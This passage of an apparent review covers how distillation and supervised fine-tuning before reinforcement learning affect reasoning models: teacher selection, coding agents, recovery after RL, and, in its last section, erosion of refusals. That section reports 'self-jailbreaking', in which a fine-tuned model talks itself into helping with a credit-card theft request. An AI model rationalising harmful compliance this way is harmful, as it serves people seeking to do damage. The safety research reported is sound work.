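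Developers can estimate how close a teacher is to the student before training. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher reword a sample of problems and picks the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. But text to which the student assigns a very high probability may teach it little. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on solutions of intermediate probability worked better than training on the most or least probable ones.

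They therefore propose the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the student assigns to the $k$-th token of a solution, and $r_k$ is that token's rank among the student's candidates, with 1 the most probable. Lower ratios are better. If every token ranks first with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.105, or 9.5, and the student has little to learn. If every token ranks second with probability 0.2, the ratio is 2/1.61, or 1.2. If every token ranks 60th with probability 0.001, the ratio is 60/6.9, or 8.7. The measure favours text whose tokens have low probability but still rank near the top of the student's candidates.

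The ratio's correlation with students' final scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, the negative log-probability in the denominator. The lower figure for surprisal fits the earlier finding that perplexity was only weakly related to the damage from chat answers. Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among six teachers, based on 200 solutions from each. The chosen teachers' students averaged 48.3, close to the 48.7 for the best possible choices. However, each correlation covers only 11 teachers, and lowering the cap on rank from 100 to 50 reduced the average correlation to 0.70. All the students were base models, so the ratio still needs testing on post-trained ones.

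Students also copy how long a teacher reasons. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, scoring 27.0, but its student scored lowest, at 19.7, while a mid-ranked teacher's student reached 22.8. Kimi-K3's student seemed to copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without the accuracy. Methods other than SFT show similar effects. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a terse teacher produced a worse student than an equally accurate but less terse one. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that, under on-policy distillation, a teacher's closeness to the student matters more than its strength.

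### Variety, difficulty and several teachers

Choosing difficult questions helped more than choosing varied ones. Guha and colleagues' student model averaged 41.3 when its coding questions came from the two best sources and 36.4 when they came from 16. Choosing questions that another model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added about four to six points over a random choice. The test of variety isn't entirely fair, because each added source ranked below the ones already in the set.

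Yang and colleagues also tested mixtures of their 11 teachers. When they chose one teacher's solution to each problem at random, the resulting students scored six to eight points below those of the best single teacher. They also scored about a point below the average of the 11 single-teacher students, so variety alone gave no benefit. Choosing the solution with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio worked much better and slightly beat the best single teacher for four of the five students. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) takes a similar approach, weighting several teachers by how well they suit the student as training proceeds.

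*Falcon-H1R* (2026) also reports lower scores and higher output entropy after mixing teachers. Higher entropy may still be useful if RL follows. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, which is post-trained, judging by its name. It used one to five teachers, with the same number of traces and the same RL for every student. Students of several teachers had higher single-attempt accuracy than the single-teacher student in all 32 comparisons. Adding teachers did not always help, since two gave an average of 30.4% and five gave 21.5%, but each condition had only one training run.

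In *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), the single-teacher model led after SFT, by 72.0 to 68.0 on telecommunications mathematics and by 59.0 to 42.0 on network logs. After 100 steps of RL, the multi-teacher model led by 75.0 to 65.2 on mathematics and by 75.0 to 72.9 on logs. The researchers credit the variety of teachers, but their multi-teacher demonstrations were also better matched to each type of task. As with ASTER's warm start, the scores straight after SFT were a poor guide to the scores after RL.

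### Why a finished model needs a better teacher

A teacher that greatly improves a base model can add little to its post-trained version. The *Klear-Reasoner* developers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions by R1's May 2025 release, the best teacher in their comparison. The resulting model scored 75.6% on AIME 2024 and 58.5% on LiveCodeBench V5, a coding test. The released Qwen3-8B, which the Qwen Team had post-trained, scored about the same, at 76.0% and 57.5%. On HMMT 2025, a harder mathematics contest, the new model scored 57.6% and the released one 44.7%, so the released model might still have learned something from the same solutions.

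Other teachers would be below a post-trained student's level. In Yang and colleagues' study, Magistral-Small scored 71.0, and fine-tuning on its solutions brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 52.2. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a post-trained model of the same size, scored 87.3 on the same tests, so training it to imitate Magistral-Small would probably make it worse. A teacher at the student's level can also do harm if its way of reasoning is unfamiliar to the student.

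How good a teacher must be to help depends on the task as well as the model. Without further training, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.7% on Raoof and colleagues' three agent benchmarks. Even GPT-5.3-Codex, their worst teacher, raised that to 11.9%.

When a mixture covers several tasks, its average quality can be high even if one part is worse than what the student already produces. Suppose a student solves 60% of problems in both mathematics and coding. A developer combines 7,000 mathematics solutions from a teacher that solves 80% of mathematics problems with 3,000 coding solutions from a teacher that solves 40% of coding problems. Suppose that after training, the student matches its teacher's performance in each subject.

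| Subject | Share of data | Teacher (%) | Student before (%) | Student after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Coding | 30% | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Weighted average | | 68 | 60 | 68 |

The student has lost a third of its coding ability, but a test with the same 70:30 split would show an eight-point gain, because the teachers' average is eight points above the student's. Leaving out the coding data would have given an average of 74%, assuming that training on mathematics didn't affect coding. Keeping only correct coding solutions might not solve the problem, since a weak teacher's correct solutions come mostly from easier problems, which the student can probably solve already. The developer has to compare teacher and student separately on each kind of task to find the weak part.

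### Coding agents trained by imitation alone

The best evidence that a good teacher can still help a heavily post-trained model comes from coding agents. Shen and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, as DeepSWE did, and used only SFT. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified with up to 32,000 tokens of context. SWE-smith is an earlier method that inserts bugs into projects and keeps the repairs that pass the tests.

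| Training from Qwen3-32B | Teacher | Examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.4 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 25.3 |
| SERA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4,776 | 30.0 |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 4,933 | 38.5 |
| SERA | GLM-4.5-Air | 16,000 | 46.6 |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | 49.5 |

The best model scored seven points higher than DeepSWE, which scored 42.2%. With 64,000 tokens of context, the best model scored 54.2%. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method needs 960 GPU-hours to match DeepSWE, including generating the data, which is about a tenth of what DeepSWE used.

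GLM-4.5-Air was a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two solve a similar share of these tasks. Shen and colleagues think one reason is that GLM's traces contain longer and more detailed reasoning. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 GLM traces and kept only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. The benefit also depends on the student, since SWE-smith's Claude traces raised the older Qwen2.5-32B to 32.6% but hardly improved Qwen3-32B.

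These results suggest a reason for DeepSWE's failed warm starts, but they don't show that Claude is always a poor teacher. SERA reached 48.5% at the longer context with 5,319 traces from Claude 4 Sonnet. GLM-4.6 was a better solver than GLM-4.5-Air, but it was a better teacher only with larger datasets. When the student was Qwen3-8B, it scored 31.7% with either teacher.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) had even better results with a teacher from the student's own family. After SFT on 155,000 successful traces from Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3-32B scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 43.0%, about the same as DeepSWE. Generating the traces cost about $130,000, so this was a far larger effort than SERA's.

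Gains from imitation can extend beyond software repair. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces from GLM-4.7, and the resulting model averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for the original model and 26.7% for DeepSWE. Their tasks were more varied than DeepSWE's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

None of these larger agents had RL after SFT, so their results don't show whether the new SFT would have made a good warm start. Raoof and colleagues tested that with Qwen3-8B. RL without a warm start raised its average on three benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. SFT on GLM-4.7's traces instead raised it to 15.1%, and RL then raised it to 21.7%. A warm start on another model's traces can therefore work for a post-trained agent, at least when the agent rarely succeeds beforehand.

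### How developers use distilled data

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, similarly writes that developers use a stronger model's outputs mainly for SFT and late pretraining, to start a model off in a new domain. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are well ahead. A developer might collect similar problems, have a frontier model solve them and use the solutions for a first round of SFT. Such datasets have contained about a million prompts, and finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. The developer then generates and filters more data and runs extensive RL.

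Lambert also says that the strongest models are often hard to use as teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He names OpenThoughts and Olmo as open projects that have struggled to update their recipes with stronger teachers. One obstacle is that companies often hide their models' full reasoning, and he thinks the outputs are very hard to train on without it. The SERA experiment with the reasoning removed supports this view.

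He expects distillation to matter less as developers get more of a model's final performance from RL. This is an informed judgement that he doesn't support with measurements, and it concerns whole training pipelines rather than one more round of SFT on a released model. It fits the results from *Klear-Reasoner*. Training a base model on a strong teacher's solutions only brought it about level with the released Qwen3-8B on two tests, and RL then added 7.6 points on AIME 2024.

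## Whether RL repairs the damage or inherits it

Most reports that SFT damaged a strong model rely on scores from just after SFT, but a developer about to run RL needs to know whether the loss will last. In ASTER, RL more than made up an 18-point loss. But when Chen, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on reasoning about captions, those models never caught up with models trained with RL directly.

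### What the score after SFT predicts

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to test how well the score after SFT predicts the score after RL. The work took more than a million GPU-hours. Two of their three starting checkpoints, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, were already post-trained, and the third was Qwen3-4B-Base. They fine-tuned each model on worked mathematics solutions, varying the number and length of the examples and the number of passes over them. They then ran GRPO with 16 responses per problem and averaged the scores over seven mathematics tests.

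In one set of runs with Llama, the score after SFT accounted for 43% of the variation in the final score. Runs with higher scores after SFT therefore usually had higher final scores, but there were many exceptions, which followed two patterns.

The first involved repeated examples. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising with more passes over the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two passes and was lower with eight than with two. In one comparison with Llama, SFT on varied, unrepeated examples gave a score 5% lower than SFT on repeated ones, but RL then took it 5.94% higher. Some repetition still helped, as two passes over half the data beat one pass over all of it in most experiments, both before and after RL.

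The second involved models trained on the shortest solutions, of roughly 700 tokens. They improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, but scored lower after RL. Kang and colleagues think that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, but teach it little of the reasoning RL needs.

Fine-tuning on short examples before RL could also leave a post-trained model worse off than RL alone. As the number of short examples grew, Mistral's score after SFT first fell and then rose above its starting level. Its score after RL also fell and recovered, but it took more examples to get back to the score that RL reached from the original checkpoint. At some dataset sizes, therefore, the model showed no damage after SFT but still scored lower after RL than it would have without SFT.

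SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score substantially, but the final score usually stayed level or fell. The exceptions were SFT on the longest examples and on a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones. The mixture gave the highest final score of any Qwen run.

Kang and colleagues found that validation loss (the SFT loss on solutions held out of training) and pass@64 were better predictors. When validation loss rose after repeated passes over the training data, the later gain from RL was smaller. The table gives the rank correlation between the final scores each measure predicted and the actual scores, where 1 means the same order.

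| Starting checkpoint | What varied in SFT | Score after SFT | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

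Validation loss has no entry in the last two rows because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

An extreme case shows why pass@64 can be more informative than the average score. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 35% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the higher average score, but its pass@64 is only 35% and GRPO can learn nothing from it. The second has a pass@64 of almost 100%, and about 94% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

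Each correlation covers only 10 to 17 fine-tuned checkpoints, so the correlations are less secure than the scale of the project suggests. Pass@64 was better at ranking checkpoints than at predicting their scores. For Mistral with varying numbers of examples and passes over the data, it accounted for 57% of the variation in final scores, compared with 79% for validation loss and 29% for the score after SFT. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned with Llama-Factory, one of the tools in which Limozin and colleagues found bugs. If the DeepSpeed bug affected these runs, each pass used only part of the data, so the best number of passes could be lower with correct software.

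### When more SFT makes RL fail

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a more extreme mismatch in two base coding models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, saving checkpoints after one to almost six passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. They repeated everything with three random seeds. The table gives average pass@1 before RL and the best average pass@10 during RL.

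| Passes of SFT | Qwen, before RL (%) | Qwen, best during RL (%) | DeepSeek, before RL (%) | DeepSeek, best during RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 35.1 | 86.1 |
| 1.9 | 16.3 | 75.0 | 38.3 | 89.1 |
| 2.9 | 15.9 | 67.1 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 17.3 | 60.8 | 41.3 | 88.1 |
| 5.8 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 41.3 | 88.8 |

The Qwen checkpoint with the highest SFT score was the worst starting point for RL. With DeepSeek, the amount of SFT made little difference to the result.

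Aphale and Liu attribute the contrast to the share of groups that provide a learning signal. With groups of eight, more than half provide none once the success rate falls below 8.3%. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint started RL at 18.7% but had fallen to 2% by step 200 in the seed they describe in detail. At that rate, about 85% of groups contain only failures. DeepSeek started at 35% or more and stayed well above 8.3%.

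This explains why Qwen had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate fell. The checkpoint that failed started RL with a higher success rate than the others, so if anything more of its groups should have been useful. Aphale and Liu argue that SFT had already narrowed that checkpoint's responses. Average entropy before RL fell from 0.227 after one pass to 0.120 after 5.8. However, they measured entropy only at the first token of the response, and it did not reliably predict performance, since the checkpoint with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than those with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse than both.

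The fall from 80.6% to 48.1% also exaggerates the lasting difference. Those figures are the best of several evaluations during training, each with 20 samples on 40 problems. In a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the lightly trained Qwen checkpoint fell from 66.3% before RL to 59.7% after, and the heavily trained one from 70.0% to 55.3%. Heavy SFT still led to the larger loss, but the gap after RL was 4.4 points instead of 32.5. RL lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint, so the RL run itself may have been part of the problem.

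Kang and colleagues found pass@64 a strong predictor, but it was not a useful one here. It stayed between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five Qwen checkpoints, a difference of fewer than two problems on a 40-problem test. One likely reason is that the test was too easy at 64 attempts.

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies. Adding a small KL penalty during RL lowered the heavily trained checkpoint's best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%, and lowered the lightly trained one's too. The other remedy was label smoothing during SFT, which reserves a little probability for every token in the vocabulary so the model can't become completely certain of one. This raised pass@1 before RL to 60.0%, but the best pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%. Since a model's pass@10 can't be lower than its pass@1, RL had apparently severely degraded the model before the first evaluation at step 50. Aphale and Liu ran each remedy with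 one seed and one setting, which is too little to show that a collapsed checkpoint can't be recovered.

### Large drops that RL reversed

A model can also score much worse after SFT and still achieve an excellent final result. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) describe THINC, a way of solving mathematics problems almost entirely by programming. The model writes a short plan in words, then a series of Python blocks, each using the output of the ones before. They started from two post-trained models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-1.7B, and fine-tuned them on 12,200 correct solutions by Qwen3.5-27B. The scores are averages over five mathematics contests.

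| Starting checkpoint | Original, with Python (%) | After SFT (%) | After SFT then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 62.9 | 48.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2 | 18.1 | 42.8 |

SFT lowered the larger model's score by almost 15 points, and RL then raised it by 29.9. The final model also beat its teacher, which scored 64.7%. Hwang, Lee and Kang say they expected the drop after SFT because they used SFT to teach the format and left accuracy to RL.

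These scores don't show what direct RL would have achieved, but ASTER offers partial evidence. It started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which used Python less and less when RL began without a warm start. In Hwang, Lee and Kang's tests, THINC scored about four points higher than ASTER's finished model. The teacher and the RL recipe also differed in some details, so the new format may not explain the whole gap.

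Deliberately training a model on bad demonstrations also did not harm the final result. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They collected wrong solutions from an early RL run and sorted the errors into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these errors into correct solutions and carried each wrong number through to the end. They made 360 corrupted training sets, varying the type and position of the error, the share of bad examples and whether the final answer was right. They ran SFT on each set, then RL on the original problems.

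After SFT on correct solutions, the model scored 43.6%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. When every SFT example contained an error, the average score was 13.8%. The worst corrupted training set left the model with a score of almost zero after SFT. After RL, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the result with correct solutions. The lowest score after RL from any corrupted start was 1.8 points below that result.

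Misra and colleagues found essentially no correlation between scores before and after RL, but the final scores were nearly all the same, which left almost no variation for the earlier scores to predict. After RL, Kang and colleagues' models differed from one another much more than Misra and colleagues' did.

Misra and colleagues got a better result with an even smaller warm start, by fine-tuning the model on eight three-line examples, each a simple addition with a wrong answer, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, the model scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% without SFT. The examples could hardly have taught arithmetic, but they showed where to put the reasoning and the final answer, which mattered because the scoring program required an exact format. A post-trained model may already know the format or be able to learn it from the prompt,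 so it would probably gain less from such examples. Still, the result suggests that SFT on full solutions, even correct ones, limited what RL could achieve.

### Gains that did not last

Some warm starts raise scores before RL without improving the final model. *Beyond Corrected Actions* gives an example. It trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on customer service tasks for airlines and shops, where the model talks to a simulated user, follows written policies and changes records with tools. SFT on traces from an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, raised the smaller model's score on held-out tasks from 47.8% to 53.3%. But after GRPO, the warm-started model beat the one trained with RL alone only in reward on the training tasks.

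The researchers suspect that SFT taught solutions specific to the training tasks and that RL on those tasks then reinforced them. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought the SFT was working.

A second warm start used the student's own mistakes. The student attempted each task, and Gemma reviewed every step with access to the correct actions. Where the student went wrong, the training example kept the mistake, and the student learned to write an explanation followed by a better action. This raised its score to 60.3% before RL. After RL it finished around 5% ahead of both alternatives, and it matched direct RL's best held-out result after about 60 steps. The comparison covers only one model, and Gemma's access to the correct actions was a large advantage. When the researchers removed that access in a separate test without RL, the success rate of three student models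 fell by 7.5% on average.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, tested how to balance the two stages with Qwen3-4B, which is already post-trained. They divided the MATH training problems between GRPO and SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, changing the SFT share in steps of 10%. The final score was highest when SFT used 30% of the problems and declined as the share rose above that. *SPEAR* attributes the decline to less variety in what the model tried during RL.

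The decline could come simply from having too little RL data, without any harm from SFT, because each problem used for SFT was no longer available for RL. Of the 7,500 problems, a 30% SFT share leaves 5,250 for RL, and a 90% share leaves 750. The RL stage also used the teacher's solutions, since part of the reward depended on reaching the same intermediate expressions in the same order. The experiment suggests that a little SFT can help a post-trained model on familiar mathematics, but the best share would probably differ if the amount of RL stayed fixed.

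### Restoring a checkpoint before RL

If too much SFT has made a model hard to improve, a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, propose repairing the later one instead. They describe the problem as a loss of plasticity, meaning that RL can no longer change the model's behavior effectively. (Ding and colleagues used the same word for the room left for improvement.)

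They fine-tuned a small base model, EvoLM-4B, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes. The two checkpoints scored almost the same on MATH-500, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but the 32-pass checkpoint had an average entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the 2-pass checkpoint. During RL, the 32-pass checkpoint had larger gradients but its weights moved less, perhaps because successive updates partly cancelled each other out.

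Their repair, which they call Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first averages the weights of the over-trained model with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight moves halfway back to its value before SFT. The second step finds the tokens where SFT changed the model's entropy most, estimates which neurons contributed most to those predictions, and returns these neurons' weights to their original values. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and three in other subjects.

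| SFT on EvoLM-4B | Mathematics, before RL | Mathematics, after RL | Other subjects, before RL | Other subjects, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 passes, then averaging | – | 19.3 | – | 14.8 |
| 32 passes, then both steps | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

The repaired model had the lowest scores before RL and the highest overall average afterwards. Averaging the weights produced most of the improvement, but it only brought the model about level with the checkpoint from two passes. If the two groups of tests count equally, the averaged model and the two-pass checkpoint both scored 17.0 after RL, and the model repaired with both steps scored 17.5. On this evidence, the method is mainly useful to someone who no longer has an earlier checkpoint.

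The results are weaker on Qwen3-8B, which its name suggests is post-trained. The tests covered customer service, which was also the RL task, and other subjects. With these two groups weighted equally, the score after RL was 53.8 with moderate SFT, 52.5 with excessive SFT and 53.9 with the repair. The repair recovered most of an eight-point loss on the retail tasks, but the over-trained model scored highest on the airline tasks. The repair pulls weights back towards an earlier version, which should suit finished models because anyone who adds SFT to a released checkpoint still has the original. But 32 passes of SFT is far more than most developers would use, and the experiments don't show whether the repair helps after an ordinary warm start on another model's responses.

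### Recoverable and lasting damage

Whether RL can repair the damage from SFT depends more on whether the model still produces good responses often enough for RL to find them than on how far its score dropped. THINC lost 15 points after SFT and recovered in RL, whereas the over-trained EvoLM and Qwen coding models gained from SFT and then did badly in RL.

Suppose a model has mostly stopped using a method that works. If it still uses the method in 1% of its responses, about one in 13 groups of eight responses will include the method, and RL can make it common again. If further SFT has cut the rate to 0.001%, only about one group in 12,500 will include it. The model's average score might be the same in both cases, because it rarely uses the method in either. This is why many passes over a small dataset can do lasting harm while the SFT score holds steady or rises.

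RL seems to repair wrong content more easily than lost variety. Misra and colleagues' model learned false arithmetic from its examples, but RL gave it frequent evidence of which answers were right. Teaching an unfamiliar format can also lower performance, but the loss can be temporary if the model still succeeds often enough to practise the format. THINC's larger model still solved almost half the contest problems after SFT, and ASTER's model also kept enough of its ability for RL to work.

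Some damage from fine-tuning may look lasting only because RL ended too early. Misra and colleagues trained until scores stopped improving, but Chen, Tu and colleagues ran only 49 steps of RL with four responses per prompt, so their fine-tuned models might have recovered further. The SFT models in Acikgoz and colleagues' study stalled by step 100 of 260, so more training is less likely to have helped them. The most heavily trained Qwen coding model did best at step 50 and then declined. Longer RL may help a model that is still improving when training ends, but a stalled model probably needs a different starting checkpoint or different RL settings.

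RL can also leave damage unrepaired if its rewards don't test the lost ability. THINC's rewards and tests cover only mathematics, so its recovery doesn't show whether SFT harmed other abilities or whether RL repaired them. On tests outside mathematics, the over-trained EvoLM model improved during RL but still scored lower than the moderately trained one.

The evidence for lasting harm from too much SFT comes mostly from base models, including EvoLM and the Qwen coding model. THINC and ASTER show that finished reasoning models can recover from a large drop, but in both cases the warm start taught a new way of using tools. Neither shows that RL would repair a finished model after SFT on ordinary worked solutions, from which the model had less to gain.

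## Effects on refusals and instruction following

A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, follows an instruction about tone or declines to guess. If supervised fine-tuning weakens one of these behaviours, RL may not restore it, and a developer who watches only the target benchmark won't notice the loss.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model could weaken its refusals even when the training data was harmless. Yong and Bach (2025) point out in *Self-Jailbreaking* that this early work used models that answer without long reasoning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K also substantially weakened refusals in two newer models of this kind, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though training on harmful examples weakened them more.

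### Refusals after SFT on reasoning traces

Yong and Bach tested nine released reasoning models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The clearest case is s1.1-7B, which other researchers made by fine-tuning the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. The starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B and 60% to 95% across the nine reasoning models. The scoring was strict. GPT-5 graded answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

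In many of these cases, the model's reasoning included a justification for helping. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and then gave a plan. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When asked to label the same requests safe or unsafe, the models were still right 95% to 99% of the time.

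*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally steep fall, from 80% to 20% on a safety test, between instruct models and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. But DeepSeek made those distilled models from base models, so they may never have had the refusals they appear to have lost. The s1.1 models are better evidence because they started from instruct models.

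### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The SFT loss depends only on the responses in the training set. If no prompt in the set is harmful, a model that refuses every harmful request can have the same loss as one that refuses none. Nothing in training preserves the refusals, and training on mathematics can change them because the same weights produce both.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such side effects inside Gemma 3 1B IT, a small post-trained model. After SFT on 2,000 GSM8K examples, the activations in a late layer were almost unchanged (0.97 similarity to the originals). But when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into more interpretable features, the similarity of those features was only 0.71. Some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. Chopra did not measure behaviour, so the link to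 refusals is an inference.

A few refusals in the SFT data may be enough to make a model refuse more. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers suppressed models' refusals and then ran SFT on part of OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. SFT substantially restored the refusals, even though the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the dataset's responses are explicit refusals.

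Missing refusals don't fully explain self-jailbreaking, since the training data for s1.1 contained none of the phrases that the model often used to excuse itself, such as "maybe the user". Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B was already more inclined to comply than its starting model by the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and that its reasoning then made it more so. They stopped the model at sentences that excused a request and had it rewrite each one until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered one of perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either measure.

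### Direct RL compared with SFT

RL on mathematics doesn't reward refusals either, but there are reasons to expect it to disturb them less. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the best policy for RL with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,\exp(g_x(r)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is a way of responding to prompt $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model, $g_x(r)$ is its chance of earning the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If the reward is unrelated to refusing, the refusal rate stays at 90%. If the reward multiplies the probability of compliant responses by three times as much as that of refusals, the refusal rate falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The proof treats each prompt separately,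 but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics could still change how the model responds to harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues also made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with RL on mathematics problems and compared the result with two released models that other groups had made from the same checkpoint by SFT on reasoning traces. The table gives the share of responses that an automatic classifier marked as harmful.

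| Training from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Varied harmful requests (%) | Harmful questions (%) | Physical danger (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10 | 16 | 6.7 |
| Direct RL | 15.7 | 12 | 14 | 6.7 |
| SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5 | 33 | 35 | 5.6 |
| SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3 | 45 | 29 | 20.2 |

Direct RL did much less damage than either SFT model, but Cho and colleagues go too far in concluding that it leaves safety intact. The first column, which covers 1,000 prompts, rose 5.8 points under RL, nearly four times the standard error. Their pooled result shows a slight fall in harmful responses, but it includes RL runs from models whose refusals were already weak, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 62.6%.

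The comparison may also make RL look better than it is. The three trained models used different data, and Cho and colleagues say their RL only kept or modestly improved reasoning scores, so it may have preserved refusals partly by changing the model less. The large gap between the two SFT models suggests that the choice of demonstrations also matters a great deal.

None of these studies tracks refusals, instruction following or honesty about uncertainty through SFT and then RL and compares the results with direct RL from the same checkpoint. The nearest evidence comes from two of Yong and Bach's nine models, which had been through both stages. Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning with SFT and RL, and NVIDIA made Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B by running RL on one of DeepSeek's distilled models. Both models still gave harmful answers to at least 60% of the requests. RL had evidently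 not made them safe, but without scores from just before RL, we can't tell whether it helped at all.

### Following instructions and admitting uncertainty

SFT on other models' chat answers caused only small losses on IF-Eval, but narrower training data can do more harm. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained two post-trained models on one task at a time, then tested them on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to GPT-4's on ordinary requests. The SFT responses came from a larger Llama model.

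| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, RL (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Instruction following | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Arithmetic game | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

Even SFT on instruction-following examples made the models much worse at ordinary requests, probably because those examples test explicit constraints, such as a word limit, more than the quality of the answer. RL on the same tasks changed the win rate by less than two points. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that gentler training settings might have prevented some of the decline from SFT.

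Kini and colleagues measured a wider range of behaviours. Their SFT group is the s1.1 series at three sizes, and their RL group is a set of released reasoning models. The RL group does not test direct RL, because the Qwen Team made at least one of its models, Qwen3-4B, mainly by distillation.

| Behaviour | Instruct | SFT | RL group | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instruction | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
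| Toxicity score, instruction to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
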